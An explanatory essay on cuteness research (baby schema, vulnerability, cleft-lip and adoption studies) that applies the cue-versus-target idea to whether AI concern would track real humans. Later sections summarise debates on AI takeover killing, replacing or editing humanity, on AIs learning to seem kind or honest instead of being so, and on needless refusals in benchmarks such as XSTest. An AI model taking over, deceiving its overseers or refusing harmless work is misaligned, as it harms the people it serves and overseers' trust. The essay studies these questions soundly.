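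The tasks may have been too easy to show a benefit, since people got about 22 of 24 trials right on the first task. Participants also rated the baby animals only slightly cuter than the adults (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5). But Nittono's groups had only 16 to 24 students each, so those results may exaggerate the benefit. Cute pictures may improve performance on some tasks, but probably by much less than 44%.

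### Imagined gifts and adoptions

Adopting a child is one of the most demanding ways to care for one, but researchers have mostly asked people to imagine it. In *Preference for Cute Infants Does Not Depend on Their Ethnicity or Species*, 180 white volunteers aged 15 to 68 each saw pairs of white babies, African babies or puppies. Other people had rated one face in each pair about 2.5 points cuter than the other on a 7-point scale. The volunteers first chose which infant they would rather give a toy, then chose from new pairs which they would rather adopt.

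The table converts the study's estimates into the chance that a typical volunteer chose the cuter face. Guessing would give 50%.

| Faces | Gave the toy to the cuter one | Adopted the cuter one |
|---|---|---|
| White babies | 76% | 77% |
| African babies | 70% | 80% |
| Puppies | 82% | 88% |

Men and women made similar choices, and age made no significant difference. These results support Lorenz's claim that the preference extends to other species, but every choice, including which puppy to adopt or toy to buy, was hypothetical. Volunteers also had to pick one of the two faces, so someone who would never own a dog could still count as preferring to adopt the cuter puppy. They knew only what the infants looked like, whereas people adopting a child also consider its age, health and history.

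The preference was at least as strong for adoption as for the toy, but this does not count against the error-cost argument, because the volunteers lost nothing by either choice. The experiment also measured which infant people preferred, not whether they would adopt either one.

In a second study, 145 of the volunteers rated how often each infant was likely to be ill, and then how cute it was. Each extra point on the illness scale went with a drop in cuteness of 0.47 points for white babies, 0.39 for African babies and 0.33 for puppies. The researchers suggest that people prefer cute infants because healthy ones take less effort to raise. That makes sense for adoption, but giving a toy takes the same effort whichever infant receives it, so the toy choices may be better evidence of what people respond to. Someone who wanted to comfort the infant in most need might have given the toy to the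 sicklier one, but most volunteers gave it to the healthier-looking one.

### Lost résumés

Keating and colleagues measured help that people actually gave. They left 584 résumés in public places, 408 in the eastern United States and 176 in and around Nairobi, each attached to a stamped, addressed envelope with a note reading "MAIL TODAY". Each résumé carried a photograph of one of eight young Americans, whose eyes and lips the researchers had either enlarged by 15% to make the face more babyish or shrunk by the same amount to make it more mature.

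Kruger cites an experiment with résumés as evidence that people help babyfaced adults more, but its results were mixed. People posted 38% of the résumés with babyish faces and 32% of those with mature faces, a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Face on the résumé | Babyish version returned | Mature version returned |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 42% | 25% |
| Black men | 37% | 44% |
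| White women | 36% | 33% |
| Black women | 40% | 25% |

The difference was significant for white men, and for Black and white women combined. For Black men it went slightly the other way. Keating and colleagues suggest that stereotypes about who suits a job in finance, which the applicants said they wanted, may have affected the result. Each group contained only two people, so an oddity in one altered photograph could have had a large effect.

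If the effect is unreliable even for something as easy as posting a stamped letter, it may be even weaker when helping is harder. Adopting a shelter dog is a much larger commitment, but nobody has randomly varied the dogs' faces to test whether they affect which dogs people adopt.

### Sympathy for people and dogs

People who mailed the résumés may have responded to weakness rather than babyishness, because students who rated the photographs thought the babyish versions looked weaker and more submissive. Psychologists have therefore asked whether people sympathize with anyone who seems vulnerable, even someone without a babyish face.

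In *Are People More Disturbed by Dog or Human Suffering?*, Levin, Arluke and Irvine (2017) gave each of 256 American students a made-up news report of a brutal beating. According to Faunalytics' summary of the study, *Comparing Reactions To Human And Dog Suffering*, the victim was a one-year-old infant, a 30-year-old adult, a puppy or a six-year-old dog. The students rated 16 emotions from 1 to 7, and six of these, including "compassionate" and "tender", made up the empathy score.

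Students felt the most empathy for the infant and the least for the adult human. The victim's age affected empathy for humans but not for dogs, and species made no significant difference overall.

A releaser theory does not easily explain these scores, because the students read about the victims and did not see their faces. They may have pictured faces, but then the puppy should have scored well above the six-year-old dog. Vulnerability explains the pattern better. A grown dog still depends on people and cannot report an attack, while students may have thought that an adult human could escape or fight back. The study measured only what students said they felt about an invented crime, so it cannot show whom they would have helped.

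Old people are a useful comparison because they can be frail without looking like babies. In *Perceived vulnerability as a common basis of moral emotions*, Dijker (2010) asked people how they felt about photographs of males and females of widely differing ages. Children and the elderly aroused the strongest feelings, such as tenderness, concern and sympathy, and adult men the weakest. These feelings were closely related to how vulnerable each person looked. But feeling tender towards a person may also make them seem more vulnerable, so the ratings do not show which came first.

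Lishner, Batson and Huss propose in *Tenderness and sympathy* that vulnerability evokes tenderness, while a current need evokes sympathy. In their experiments, vulnerable people evoked tenderness even when they had no current need. This would explain why someone can feel tenderness toward a sleeping baby without feeling any urge to rescue it.

In 2008, Lishner and colleagues reported that people felt more concern for a person in need whose face looked infant-like. In *Failure to Replicate the Infant-like Characteristics Effect on Empathic Concern*, Blankenship, Bullock and colleagues (2021), including Lishner, repeated the experiment three times online, without any contact between researchers and participants, and found little evidence of the effect.

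*Infant-Like Characteristics and Gender on Perception and Empathic Concern*, McDowell's master's-level test of the same idea with male and female faces, also found no effect on concern. But participants did not think the infant-like faces looked more childlike either, so the faces may not have been babyish enough to test the theory. This makes the study weaker evidence than the three online replications.

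On this evidence, perceived vulnerability explains sympathy better than facial features do. A babyish face may still matter as one sign of vulnerability, especially when people have no other information. Once they read that someone is hurt or in danger, the shape of the face may have little further effect on their sympathy.

### Less attractive babies

If people respond to features instead of need, babies who lack those features should receive less care. In *Infant attractiveness predicts maternal behaviors and attitudes*, Langlois, Casey and colleagues (1995) looked for this by watching mothers feed and play with their firstborn babies. They observed 144 mothers in hospital after the birth and 115 when the babies were three months old.

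Mothers of more attractive babies were more affectionate and playful, while mothers of less attractive babies paid more attention to other people and spent more time on routine care. Mothers of less attractive babies also had more negative attitudes towards them, though there were fewer differences in attitude than in behaviour. The study does not suggest that these mothers neglected their babies' basic needs.

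It also doesn't show that the babies' faces caused the difference. A baby who is unwell may look less attractive and also respond less to play. *Attractiveness in young children*, a study of 50 children aged one to three, found that more attractive girls made more attempts to communicate at home and in play groups. Adults might have been responding to that behavior, or the girls might have communicated more because adults had been warmer to them. Observing mothers soon after birth makes the second explanation less likely, because they have had little time to influence their babies' behavior.

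Using dolls lets researchers remove the baby's own behaviour from the comparison. In *Differential caregiving behaviors elicited by infant attractiveness*, a psychology thesis, 87 adults first looked at photographs of infants while electrodes recorded their facial muscle activity. Less attractive infants produced more activity in the frowning muscle and in a muscle that raises the upper lip when people are disgusted. The same adults then looked after two infant simulator dolls, one attractive and one unattractive.

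People's reported mood and openly stated biases predicted how well they cared for the simulators, but their muscle reactions did not. This is a problem for inferring care from fast, involuntary reactions, including the tiny smiles that Miesler and colleagues recorded when people looked at babyfaced cars. But people looking after a doll in a study know that researchers are measuring their care, and may try harder than they would at home.

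Premature babies could suffer more from any such bias because they depend on hospital staff as well as their parents. Kawaguchi and Waller cite a study in which premature infants whom nurses rated as more attractive thrived better. Nurses may have given those babies more attention, but a stronger baby probably looks better to a nurse and grows faster whatever the nurse does. The nurses may also have known which babies were doing well when they rated them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need ratings from strangers, a measure of each baby's health at birth, and a record of how much attention the staff gave.

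Kawaguchi and Waller also describe an early study in which physically abused children had older-looking facial proportions than other children of the same age. An adult might expect too much self-control from a child who looks older than they are, and then punish the child for falling short. But abuse and neglect can also affect a child's growth, and this kind of comparison cannot show whether the children looked older before the abuse began.

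### Babies with a cleft lip

Researchers can test the effect of an unusual face more directly by altering a photograph. About one baby in 700 in the United Kingdom is born with a cleft lip or palate, a gap where parts of the mouth did not join before birth. *In the mind of the beholder* (Hunt, Rayson and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which people rated babies with clefts as less cute, looked at them for less time and, in answer to hypothetical questions, said they were less willing to care for them.

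In their experiment, Hunt and colleagues used photographs of babies and copies with a digitally added cleft lip. Each face appeared with a cleft for some women and without one for others, and no participant saw both versions of the same baby. Before any training, the women rated the faces with clefts as less cute (*p* < 0.001). Because the two versions were otherwise identical, the cleft itself must have caused the lower ratings.

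The babies with clefts still had the features on Lorenz's list, however, because adding a cleft does not change the forehead, eyes or cheeks. People may react separately to signs of illness or to anything unusual in a face, and this reaction can reduce cuteness even when all the infant features are present. Lorenz's theory needs an addition like this to explain the result.

The experiment mainly tested whether familiarity changes the response. The participants were young women without children who had no experience of clefts. Of the 85 who completed the study, 41 received a week of training and 44 received none. Each day the trained group read about 20 slides, typically with a photograph of a baby with a cleft and a short text. The slides explained causes, feeding and surgery, and two of the seven sessions presented mothers' own stories. The women spent an average of about 43 minutes in total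 on the training.

When both groups rated the faces again, the untrained women still found babies with clefts less cute than other babies, while the trained women now rated them about the same. None of the babies in the rating task had appeared in the training, so the trained women had not simply got used to particular faces.

This is good evidence that experience can change how cute an atypical face looks, but the reason is unclear. The trained women may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, or felt unkind giving low ratings after reading the mothers' stories. The untrained women were not given a comparable task, such as reading about ordinary babies for a week. Repeated exposure might also have changed the trained women's sense of an average baby's face, much as looking at less cute babies made the next ones look cuter in *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies*. Giving one group only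 the photographs and another only the text would show which part of the training mattered.

The women became familiar with a condition, not with a particular child as parents do. In *The bonnie baby*, Parsons, Young and colleagues used the training task that Kringelbach describes and found that learning a baby's temperament changed how cute the baby looked. The two experiments suggest that either kind of knowledge can partly correct a first response to a face. Neither experiment measured whether people then treated a baby better.

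Hunt and colleagues cite research in which mothers of babies with a cleft looked at their baby's mouth less than other mothers did, especially when the cleft was severe. Mothers who looked less at the mouth also copied their baby's expressions less often, and such copying helps a baby's social development. This behaviour may have had little to do with cuteness, since a mother might avoid looking at a cleft because it worries her. A useful next study would offer the training to a randomly chosen group of expectant parents whose baby has a cleft, and later film both these families and the rest at play.

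### Errors in both directions

People who rely on an imperfect cue to decide whom to care for will miss some infants in need and respond to some other things as well. Suppose infants in need average 2 on a scale of how babyish they look and everything else averages 0, with scores in each group normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who responds to anything above 1 misses 16% of the infants and responds to 16% of everything else. Lowering the threshold to 0 reduces the share of infants missed to 2%, but the person then responds to half of everything else.

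According to the error-cost argument, selection should have favoured a lower threshold for responses that take little effort, so false positives should be common and false negatives rare. Some false positives, such as helping a beaten dog, are not moral mistakes.

The evidence is stronger for false positives. In experiments that changed only the features, people found cats and even cars cuter when they looked more babyish, though there is much less evidence that people then look after them. For false negatives, experiments show that people give lower ratings to babies with weaker infant features or a cleft lip, but the evidence on how people treat real babies is almost entirely correlational. It usually shows less affection rather than a complete absence of care.

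This difference is partly due to research ethics. Researchers can show people pictures of babyfaced cars, but they cannot make a baby's face less appealing to test whether its parents neglect it. False negatives could therefore be more common than the evidence suggests, and even a slight lack of affection could harm a baby if it continued for months.

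## Whether an AI's concern for humans could be keyed to signs of humanness

An AI that cared about people could make both kinds of error too. Developers train today's AI systems on text that people wrote, and then on people's approval of the systems' answers. This may produce something like concern, meaning a tendency, whether or not the AI feels anything, to choose what is better for someone even when that somewhat hinders the AI's other goals. The dispute is over whether this concern would be for people or for anything with enough surface cues of humanness, such as a face, a name or first-person emotional language. These cues usually go with a person but can occur without one.

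Training could easily leave open whether an AI cares about people or about messages that sound like them. As long as almost every such message comes from a person, both kinds of AI will behave the same way and earn the same approval. They will differ only when the cue is separated from its target, as when Lorenz's jackdaws reacted to the bathing suit he was carrying as if it were a jackdaw. A powerful AI might be able to create this separation itself, by making things that seem more human than people do.

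The main positions concern future systems more capable than people, so they rest mostly on argument and analogy.

### Artificial horses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two central reasons: people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

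*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025) considers an AI that does care slightly. It rejects the argument that an AI which acts nicely 95% of the time must be 95% nice and will leave people a fair share of the future, because the AI's preferences would affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise keep a version "edited to be more palatable to it".

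In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of horses, whose numbers fell by more than 80% from a peak around 1910. Some horses remained useful, and people kept others because they loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares think even fewer real horses would have survived if people could have bought artificial ones of roughly the same shape that were cheaper, easier to ride, and "more personable and loving and convenient". For people who like horses, such a machine would be a supernormal stimulus, though Yudkowsky and Soares don't use that term.

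Soares had made a similar point in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He wrote that, to be safe, people need an AI that enjoys having them around more than it would enjoy any "puppets" it could build from the same matter. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly like humans. But he did not count humanity as surviving if only an optimised copy of it remained.

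Giving the AI more resources would not help, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose an AI sets aside a billionth of its resources to satisfy a liking for human company. Each unit it uses earns 10 points if it goes to existing people, 12 if it goes to edited people, and 15 if it goes to purpose-built companions. An AI that wants the most points will use everything it set aside on the companions. If that amount grows a thousandfold, the AI will have a thousand times as many companions and still keep no people.

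The result assumes that the AI values the thousandth companion as much as the first. If each new companion added less, the AI would at some point gain more from keeping existing people than from adding another companion, and it would keep some of each. The result also assumes that the AI cares about a kind of company and not about anyone in particular. An AI attached to particular people would not replace them, just as a rider who loves one old mare would not swap her for a better horse.

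Pug breeding is a real case of this kind of editing. The breeders were genuinely fond of dogs, but partly for how they looked. On the other hand, most people who could buy a stuffed or robot dog still want a real one. This is only slightly reassuring, because today's robot dogs are much worse company than the artificial horses in the example.

Even if an AI instead picked up a better concept from its training text, such as "free people getting what they want", Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most ways of interpreting it would end badly. The AI might grant every wish, so that humanity ends the first time someone wishes for it. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever. Or it might make a vast number of false positives by counting nearly all living things as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions,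 because they do not expect an AI to get even this close to caring.

They write that an AI could in principle aim at whatever people are trying to achieve, without anyone having to list every human value. But they doubt that developers can reliably produce this motive with present training methods, especially while racing one another.

### Actual cows

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), also fears an AI takeover. He puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he objected to Soares's near certainty by asking what an AI would have to give up to spare people. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month and take between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

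At that price, a tiny preference in either direction would decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks people would willingly spend far more than that on many goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Some of these are false positives, but they support his point that minds with messy preferences spend a little on many things.

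This does not answer the argument about substitutes, because an AI could spend its billionth on companions. Christiano addressed that argument in another exchange with Soares the same year. He argued that people care a little about actual cows getting what the cows actually want. If people only enjoyed the look of cows, highly optimised cow-shaped objects would satisfy them better. He called this concern "kindness" and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend helping the weak agents that happen to exist.

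Kindness in this sense is defined by who it is for, so a substitute does not satisfy it at all. In the earlier calculation, existing people would still score 10, but edited people and companions would score 0, so even the smallest budget would go to existing people.

An obvious objection is that people eat cows, and spend much more on raising them for meat than on helping them. Christiano answers that people kill cows because doing so meaningfully serves their other goals, and that they would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. The example therefore supports a concern that prevails only when acting on it requires little sacrifice, so his estimate of how much an AI would lose by sparing humans is crucial. He accepts that the loss could be larger if several AIs were fighting one another, because a lead of a few days could then decide who got most of the resources. He thinks this is the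 most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

### Kindness as a misfiring

Lorenz thought tenderness towards animals was an instinct directed at the wrong object. Christiano considered a more general claim, that kindness is only a misfiring of attachment to babies or care for relatives. If so, an AI with no babies or relatives would have no such attachment or care to misfire.

He replied that training also puts pressure on an AI, because developers select systems that do things people like and seem kind. He saw no reason to think this was less likely than human evolution to produce kindness. If anything, he thought, people have had stronger incentives to be unkind. He also pointed out that people can easily tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, yet care a little about all of them, so their kindness does not come simply from failing to notice the difference.

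The study in which students read about beaten people and dogs gives him some support, because their sympathy for the dogs did not depend on the animals' age. A response to babies can first extend to animals by mistake and later become concern for anyone who is suffering.

His point about seeming kind is less reassuring. If people approve of an AI because it seems kind, they are responding to a cue, and training on their approval may strengthen the AI's appearance of kindness more than its concern for humans.

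### What helping someone would mean

Soares replied that Christiano's "kindness" was too loosely defined to be much comfort. He asked whether a kind AI that aimed to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. A baby has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that served only the baby's present wishes might keep it a baby.

He also doubted that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that people who met a young alien species would rather teach the aliens the meaning of friendship than give them what they already wanted. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. On this view, even someone who sincerely cares about fish tends to replace what the fish want with a similar goal that the helper likes better.

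Christiano thought ordinary people would behave differently. If they tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated the help, they would try something else. He imagined humans arriving among a weaker species that could talk. The creatures wondered whether the humans would murder them all or impose changes just as bad. Well-meaning people would ask the creatures, learn that they did not want to be murdered, and not murder them. He said it was misleading to suggest that behaving this way requires a rare and precise form of caring.

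Soares then changed the example. He worried less that the creatures would object than that they would agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. This is harder to answer because there is no single refusal for a kind AI to respect. Christiano replied that respecting someone's preferences normally includes respecting their independence, and that an AI could avoid killing people without working out what they would want after ideal reflection.

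Oliver Habryka, who joined the exchange, suggested that an AI with some concern for humanlike things might take as its standard an ideal that it judged more human than any existing human. He speculated that a language model's ideal might be a mind much better than a person at producing internet text. He doubted that many such ideals would count as human by his own standards. Another participant objected that a kind person does not try to maximise kindness, so an AI need not seek out whatever would most trigger its concern.

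An AI's concern for humans could keep growing as the cue, signs of humanness, gets stronger, as the oystercatcher's response to eggs did. Or it could level off near the cue's natural value, as mothers' ratings of infant faces did. Which happens probably depends on how its developers trained it.

By the end, the disagreement between Christiano and Soares had narrowed. In Soares's rough summary, Christiano argued that humans are the only advanced minds anyone has observed, and that they came to care a little about other creatures in a fairly reasonable way. One might therefore start with about a 50% chance that the next kind of mind would do the same. Arguments about the peculiarities of human history might lower that to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

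Lowering the probability that AIs have such concern from 50% to 10% takes an observation that is nine times as likely if they lack it as if they have it. Lowering it from 50% to 0.1% takes one that is 999 times as likely. Speculation about how human kindness evolved is hardly that strong, though one example is also a weak basis for starting at 50%.

Soares said the discussion had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He still doubted that doing right by others in an intuitively reasonable way is a simple or natural thing for a mind to value. The discussion had brought the two closer on whether humans would survive than on whether the AI would alter them.

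### Byrnes on the moral circle

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, asks how developers could deliberately build concern for people into an AI. He has in mind a hypothetical AI that, unlike today's language models, would learn the way he thinks the brain does, guided by a reward function (code that scores what happens as good or bad). In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he writes that one of his main worries is that such an AI would end up with the wrong moral circle.

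The moral circle separates those whose welfare counts from everything else. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites research in which people routinely left AI systems outside it, but showed more concern for them when researchers emphasised the systems' likeness to humans. People's own moral circles are thus somewhat sensitive to surface cues.

To explain this sensitivity, Byrnes hypothesizes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) that evolution gave people crude detectors for other humans, in or near the brainstem. These detectors respond to cues such as faces, gaits and voices, and they switch on a signal meaning roughly "I am thinking of another person". Byrnes compares them to an innate spider detector, which reacts to harmless centipedes and misses a venomous spider that looks odd and keeps still.

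A second system then learns which thoughts tend to occur when the crude detector's signal is on, and becomes able to switch the signal on itself. It can do this in response to ideas the detector could never recognise, which is why someone can feel for a friend in another city without seeing a face.

When a simple detector trains a learning system, the detector's mistakes can also last. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how this might work in newly hatched geese, which follow the first suitable object they see. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a simple detector picks out something mother-like, and a learning system records what it looks like and then stops learning. The object is nearly always the mother, but it can be a boot or a box, and the gosling might then follow the wrong thing even though it recognises it very accurately.

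In people, Byrnes thinks, the signal helps to produce what he calls Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. His *Social drives 1* (2025) lists five ways in which sympathy can fail when it should not:

1. a person is not thinking about the sufferer at all;
2. they are, but see a deformity or a kind of automaton instead of a person;
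3. they see the sufferer as an enemy;
4. they see the sufferer as unimportant;
5. they wrongly believe that the sufferer is fine.

People also have a motive to make these errors. Seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, and people can relieve the discomfort by looking away as well as by helping. Lorenz's lock-and-key analogy doesn't account for this motive. An AI rewarded in the same way might learn to avoid noticing the people it harmed, even if its detectors could recognise them perfectly.

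It matters which of the five failures is most common. In *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, Enock, Tipper and Over (2021) argue that people's biases about who feels what come from preferring their own group, not from seeing outsiders as less human. If this holds for sympathy generally, the third failure is a bigger problem than the second, and a better person detector would not solve it. Byrnes would leave out the part of the human system that makes an enemy's pain enjoyable.

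Byrnes's example of the opposite error is an AI that cares so much about the "welfare" of teddy bears that it spends resources on them that could have helped people. As a real case, he cites Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's language model LaMDA. Calling Lemoine's case an error is Byrnes's opinion, and it assumes that LaMDA had no welfare to protect.

Culture may also affect which things people feel concern for. Byrnes speculates that until sometime around 1300 to 800 BC, adults in the Near East generally responded to realistic images as if they were alive, which would explain why people in Mesopotamia fed and dressed statues. If he is right, people with the same innate detectors can have very different moral circles.

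One person's fondness for a teddy bear does little harm, but an AI's misplaced concern could extend to a huge number of things. Suppose an AI divides its help equally among 8 billion people and 80 billion artificial characters that seem human but feel nothing. People would then get one eleventh of the help, about 9%, even if nobody had excluded them.

Byrnes suggests building the detectors with ordinary machine learning, which already recognises faces and speech well, and tuning them to respond to people but not animals. He expects animals to do well anyway, because people generally want them to when it requires no sacrifice. Tuning would prevent some false positives, but a face detector can still respond to a picture of a face.

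The designers would also have to decide how long the detectors should keep training the AI. If the training never stops, new technology will eventually produce things that trigger the detectors but aren't what the designers intended, such as convincing artificial people. If it stops, as it does in the gosling, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing, and what it learned earlier will no longer mean the same thing. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept, but leans towards continuing if he has to choose.

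Approval from real people would not fully solve the problem. Byrnes thinks an AI would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because knowing how it comes across helps it predict what the other person will do next. The same is probably true of kindness.

### What carries over from cuteness

The analogy with cuteness broadly holds. Evolution and training can both reward a response to cues that usually accompany the target, so errors can occur in both directions, and someone can exploit the cues by exaggerating them. But a large part of the analogy fails if an AI's concern depends on a learned concept of a person rather than a feature detector. Lorenz's mechanism responds to a doll even in someone who knows it is a doll, whereas a good concept of a person includes the fact that dolls feel nothing, so knowledge could correct the error. The error-cost argument does not apply either,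 because developers, not infant deaths, determine which mistakes training penalises. A learned concept has its own weaknesses, though. Its boundary depends on past examples, which may be little help in classifying an edited human. A change could also make someone a better match for the concept but a worse version of themselves, much as widening a kitten's eyes makes it more like a baby and less like a kitten. Having the concept doesn't guarantee concern, either. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes argues that brains readily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta, so an AI could understand perfectly what a person is and still not care about people.

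### Facts that would change their minds

Christiano and Soares named some of the facts on which they disagree, and others follow from the arguments.

1. Would an AI replace people if it could? Suppose a capable AI could cheaply make happier substitutes, and refused because the existing people objected. If it kept refusing when nobody was checking, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose much of their case. If it made the substitutes, Christiano's comparison with cows would look wrong. Researchers can try small versions of this on present models.

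2. Does kindness hold an AI back in training? Christiano accepts that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious disadvantage. He found one argument for pessimism compelling, that evolution shaped people's motives while they were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. He thinks it matters only if kindness is a disadvantage in that training.

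3. How many causes does human kindness have? If it has many independent ones, Christiano argues, other minds will probably have some of their own. If it all comes from attachment to babies, humans could easily be an exception. The finding that people sympathise with vulnerable adults and grown dogs counts somewhat against a single cause.

4. What would it cost to spare people? Christiano's optimism depends on a very low price. A war between AIs, or a much larger gain from using up the Earth quickly, would make a tiny preference too weak to matter.

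5. Do the detectors Byrnes describes exist? He suggests that neuroscientists find one, such as the face detector, and trace where its signals go. If they found no common signal for "another person", developers would have no such mechanism to copy, and his account of both errors would need another basis.

6. Does concern keep its target as an AI learns more? Habryka compares present ideas of kindness to past concern for gods and spirits, which faded as people came to understand the world differently. Others in the exchange expected an AI with any kindness to protect it while improving itself. An AI whose concern stayed with the same people through large changes in its knowledge would count against Habryka, and would also make Byrnes's choice about when to stop teaching less difficult.

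## What present AI systems show, and how the question could be tested

Researchers can already test whether a system that learns from examples overgeneralises as people do, although the dispute over future AI rests mostly on argument. Zebrowitz tried an early version of such a test more than twenty years ago to find out whether babyfaced adults look like babies, or whether their round faces only remind people of kindly figures such as Santa Claus.

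### Networks trained to recognise babies

In *Trait Impressions as Overgeneralized Responses to Adaptively Significant Facial Qualities*, Zebrowitz, Fellous and colleagues (2003) trained neural networks to tell 30 babies aged 5 to 9 months from 30 young adults. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. These networks received 18 measurements of each face, including how round it was, and no pictures. Each network's "baby" unit scored faces from 0 to 100, with higher scores for faces more like a baby's.

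The researchers trained 20 networks, each on a different random selection of 40 faces, and tested each on the other 20. The baby unit averaged 82 for babies and 16 for adults. They then gave the networks facial measurements from 80 new adults, half of them babyfaced. These adults averaged only 18, but their scores ranged from 6 to 45. People who saw the photographs rated the higher-scoring adults as more babyfaced, warmer, physically weaker, more submissive and more naive.

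The networks had no information about what babies are like, so the scores reflect only the shapes of the faces. This is good evidence that babyfaced adults resemble babies and that the resemblance affects how people see them. But the effect was modest. Resemblance to a baby accounted for roughly 7% to 10% of the variation in each of these ratings, and the link with warmth was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the faces' attractiveness.

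The choice of training faces may explain some of the higher scores. Nearly all the adults came from the 30% whom people had rated most mature-faced, so the networks were not trained to distinguish babies from babyfaced adults. Including babyfaced adults in the training, labelled as adults, might have lowered the scores for such faces.

The networks made a bigger error in another experiment, where 40 elderly faces averaged 29 on the baby unit, compared with 19 for young adults. One elderly face scored 58, so the networks on average put that person closer to the babies than to the adults. Bone loss gives old people small jaws, double chins and jowls, which babies also have. Human judges, who could also see wrinkles and grey hair, rated the elderly faces as less babyfaced than the young ones.

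Like the face-recognition models mentioned earlier, the networks overgeneralised without any evolutionary history. Their training data included no old people, and they had only two categories available, so they sorted the new faces by the measurements that had separated those categories. But the networks only classified faces and had no tendency to help anyone, so they cannot show whether a system's concern would overgeneralise in the same way.

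### Victims, animals and users

Today's language models give advice, make moral judgements and carry out tasks for people, so researchers can look for something closer to concern. One candidate is the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to give more to help one named, vividly described person than to help many anonymous ones. A model with the same tendency would respond more to vivid detail than to need. Direct tests of this effect on current models are hard to find.

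The closest evidence concerns a different bias, the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have been wronged. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that several models rated a person's moral character higher on a 9-point scale when the person was the victim of a minor harm. The increase was 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1 (close to the human figure), 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.4 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

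The bias depended on the story as well as the model. In scenarios about whether the victim had consented to something beforehand, DeepSeek V3.1 showed no increase and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed an increase of 1.1. A model that judges a victim favorably also may not give that victim more help. To test the identifiable victim effect, researchers could ask a model to divide a fixed sum between one child with a name and a life story and ten children described only as having the same illness.

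According to *Speciesism in AI* (2025), most of the models tested scored slightly below the average person on a questionnaire that measures how far someone favours humans over other species. But in a text completion task, the models often accepted or elaborated on statements about pigs, cows or chickens, while almost always refusing when the statements concerned cats, dogs or dolphins.

The paper tentatively suggests that models favour humans mainly because they attribute greater mental abilities to them. That could explain why a model puts a person before a pig, but it does not easily explain why a model would protect a cat and not a pig, since pigs are not obviously less intelligent than cats. A more likely explanation is that the models learned from text written by people who eat pigs and keep cats as pets. The models received no images of the animals, so baby schema cannot have affected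 them directly, though it may have influenced which animals people wrote about fondly.

The comparison covered humans and animals, so it gives no evidence about the weight models put on other AI systems. Researchers also don't seem to have tested whether a model treats its user differently when told the user is a person rather than a program. There is even less evidence from models that interpret pictures. Researchers could start by showing a model two of Glocker and colleagues' altered photographs of infants, asking which infant should get the last place in a nursery, and checking whether it picks the one with the rounder face.

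### Needless refusals

The clearest case of wording that triggers misplaced concern is a model's refusal of a harmless request. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a process, which is the programmer's term for stopping a running program, even though a program cannot be hurt. The alarming word is the cue, and a real risk of harm is the target that refusals are meant to address.

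In 2024, Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, an early benchmark for such errors, with 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that the benchmark pairs safe requests containing sensitive words with unsafe counterparts, so a model has to judge what the person intends. A model that went only by the words would refuse about as many safe requests as unsafe ones.

Models from a few years ago, now long superseded, did much better than that. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which counts a partial refusal as a refusal, OpenAI's o1 properly answered 93% of the safe requests, Gemini 1.5 Flash 94% and Claude 3.5 88%. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that the requests may be getting too easy for the best models, so a newer model could score almost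 perfectly and still fail on less familiar wording.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026) reports XSTest results for a research model trained to give a fixed refusal to unsafe requests. The model refused 9.2% of the safe requests (23 false positives out of 250) and 76% of the unsafe ones (48 false negatives out of 200). It was clearly responding to more than alarming words, but it made both kinds of error.

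A refusal rate means little unless it covers both kinds of request, because a model can avoid every needless refusal by refusing nothing. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares 18 leading models on 141 biology prompts, deals with this by subtracting one rate from the other:

*J* = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused.

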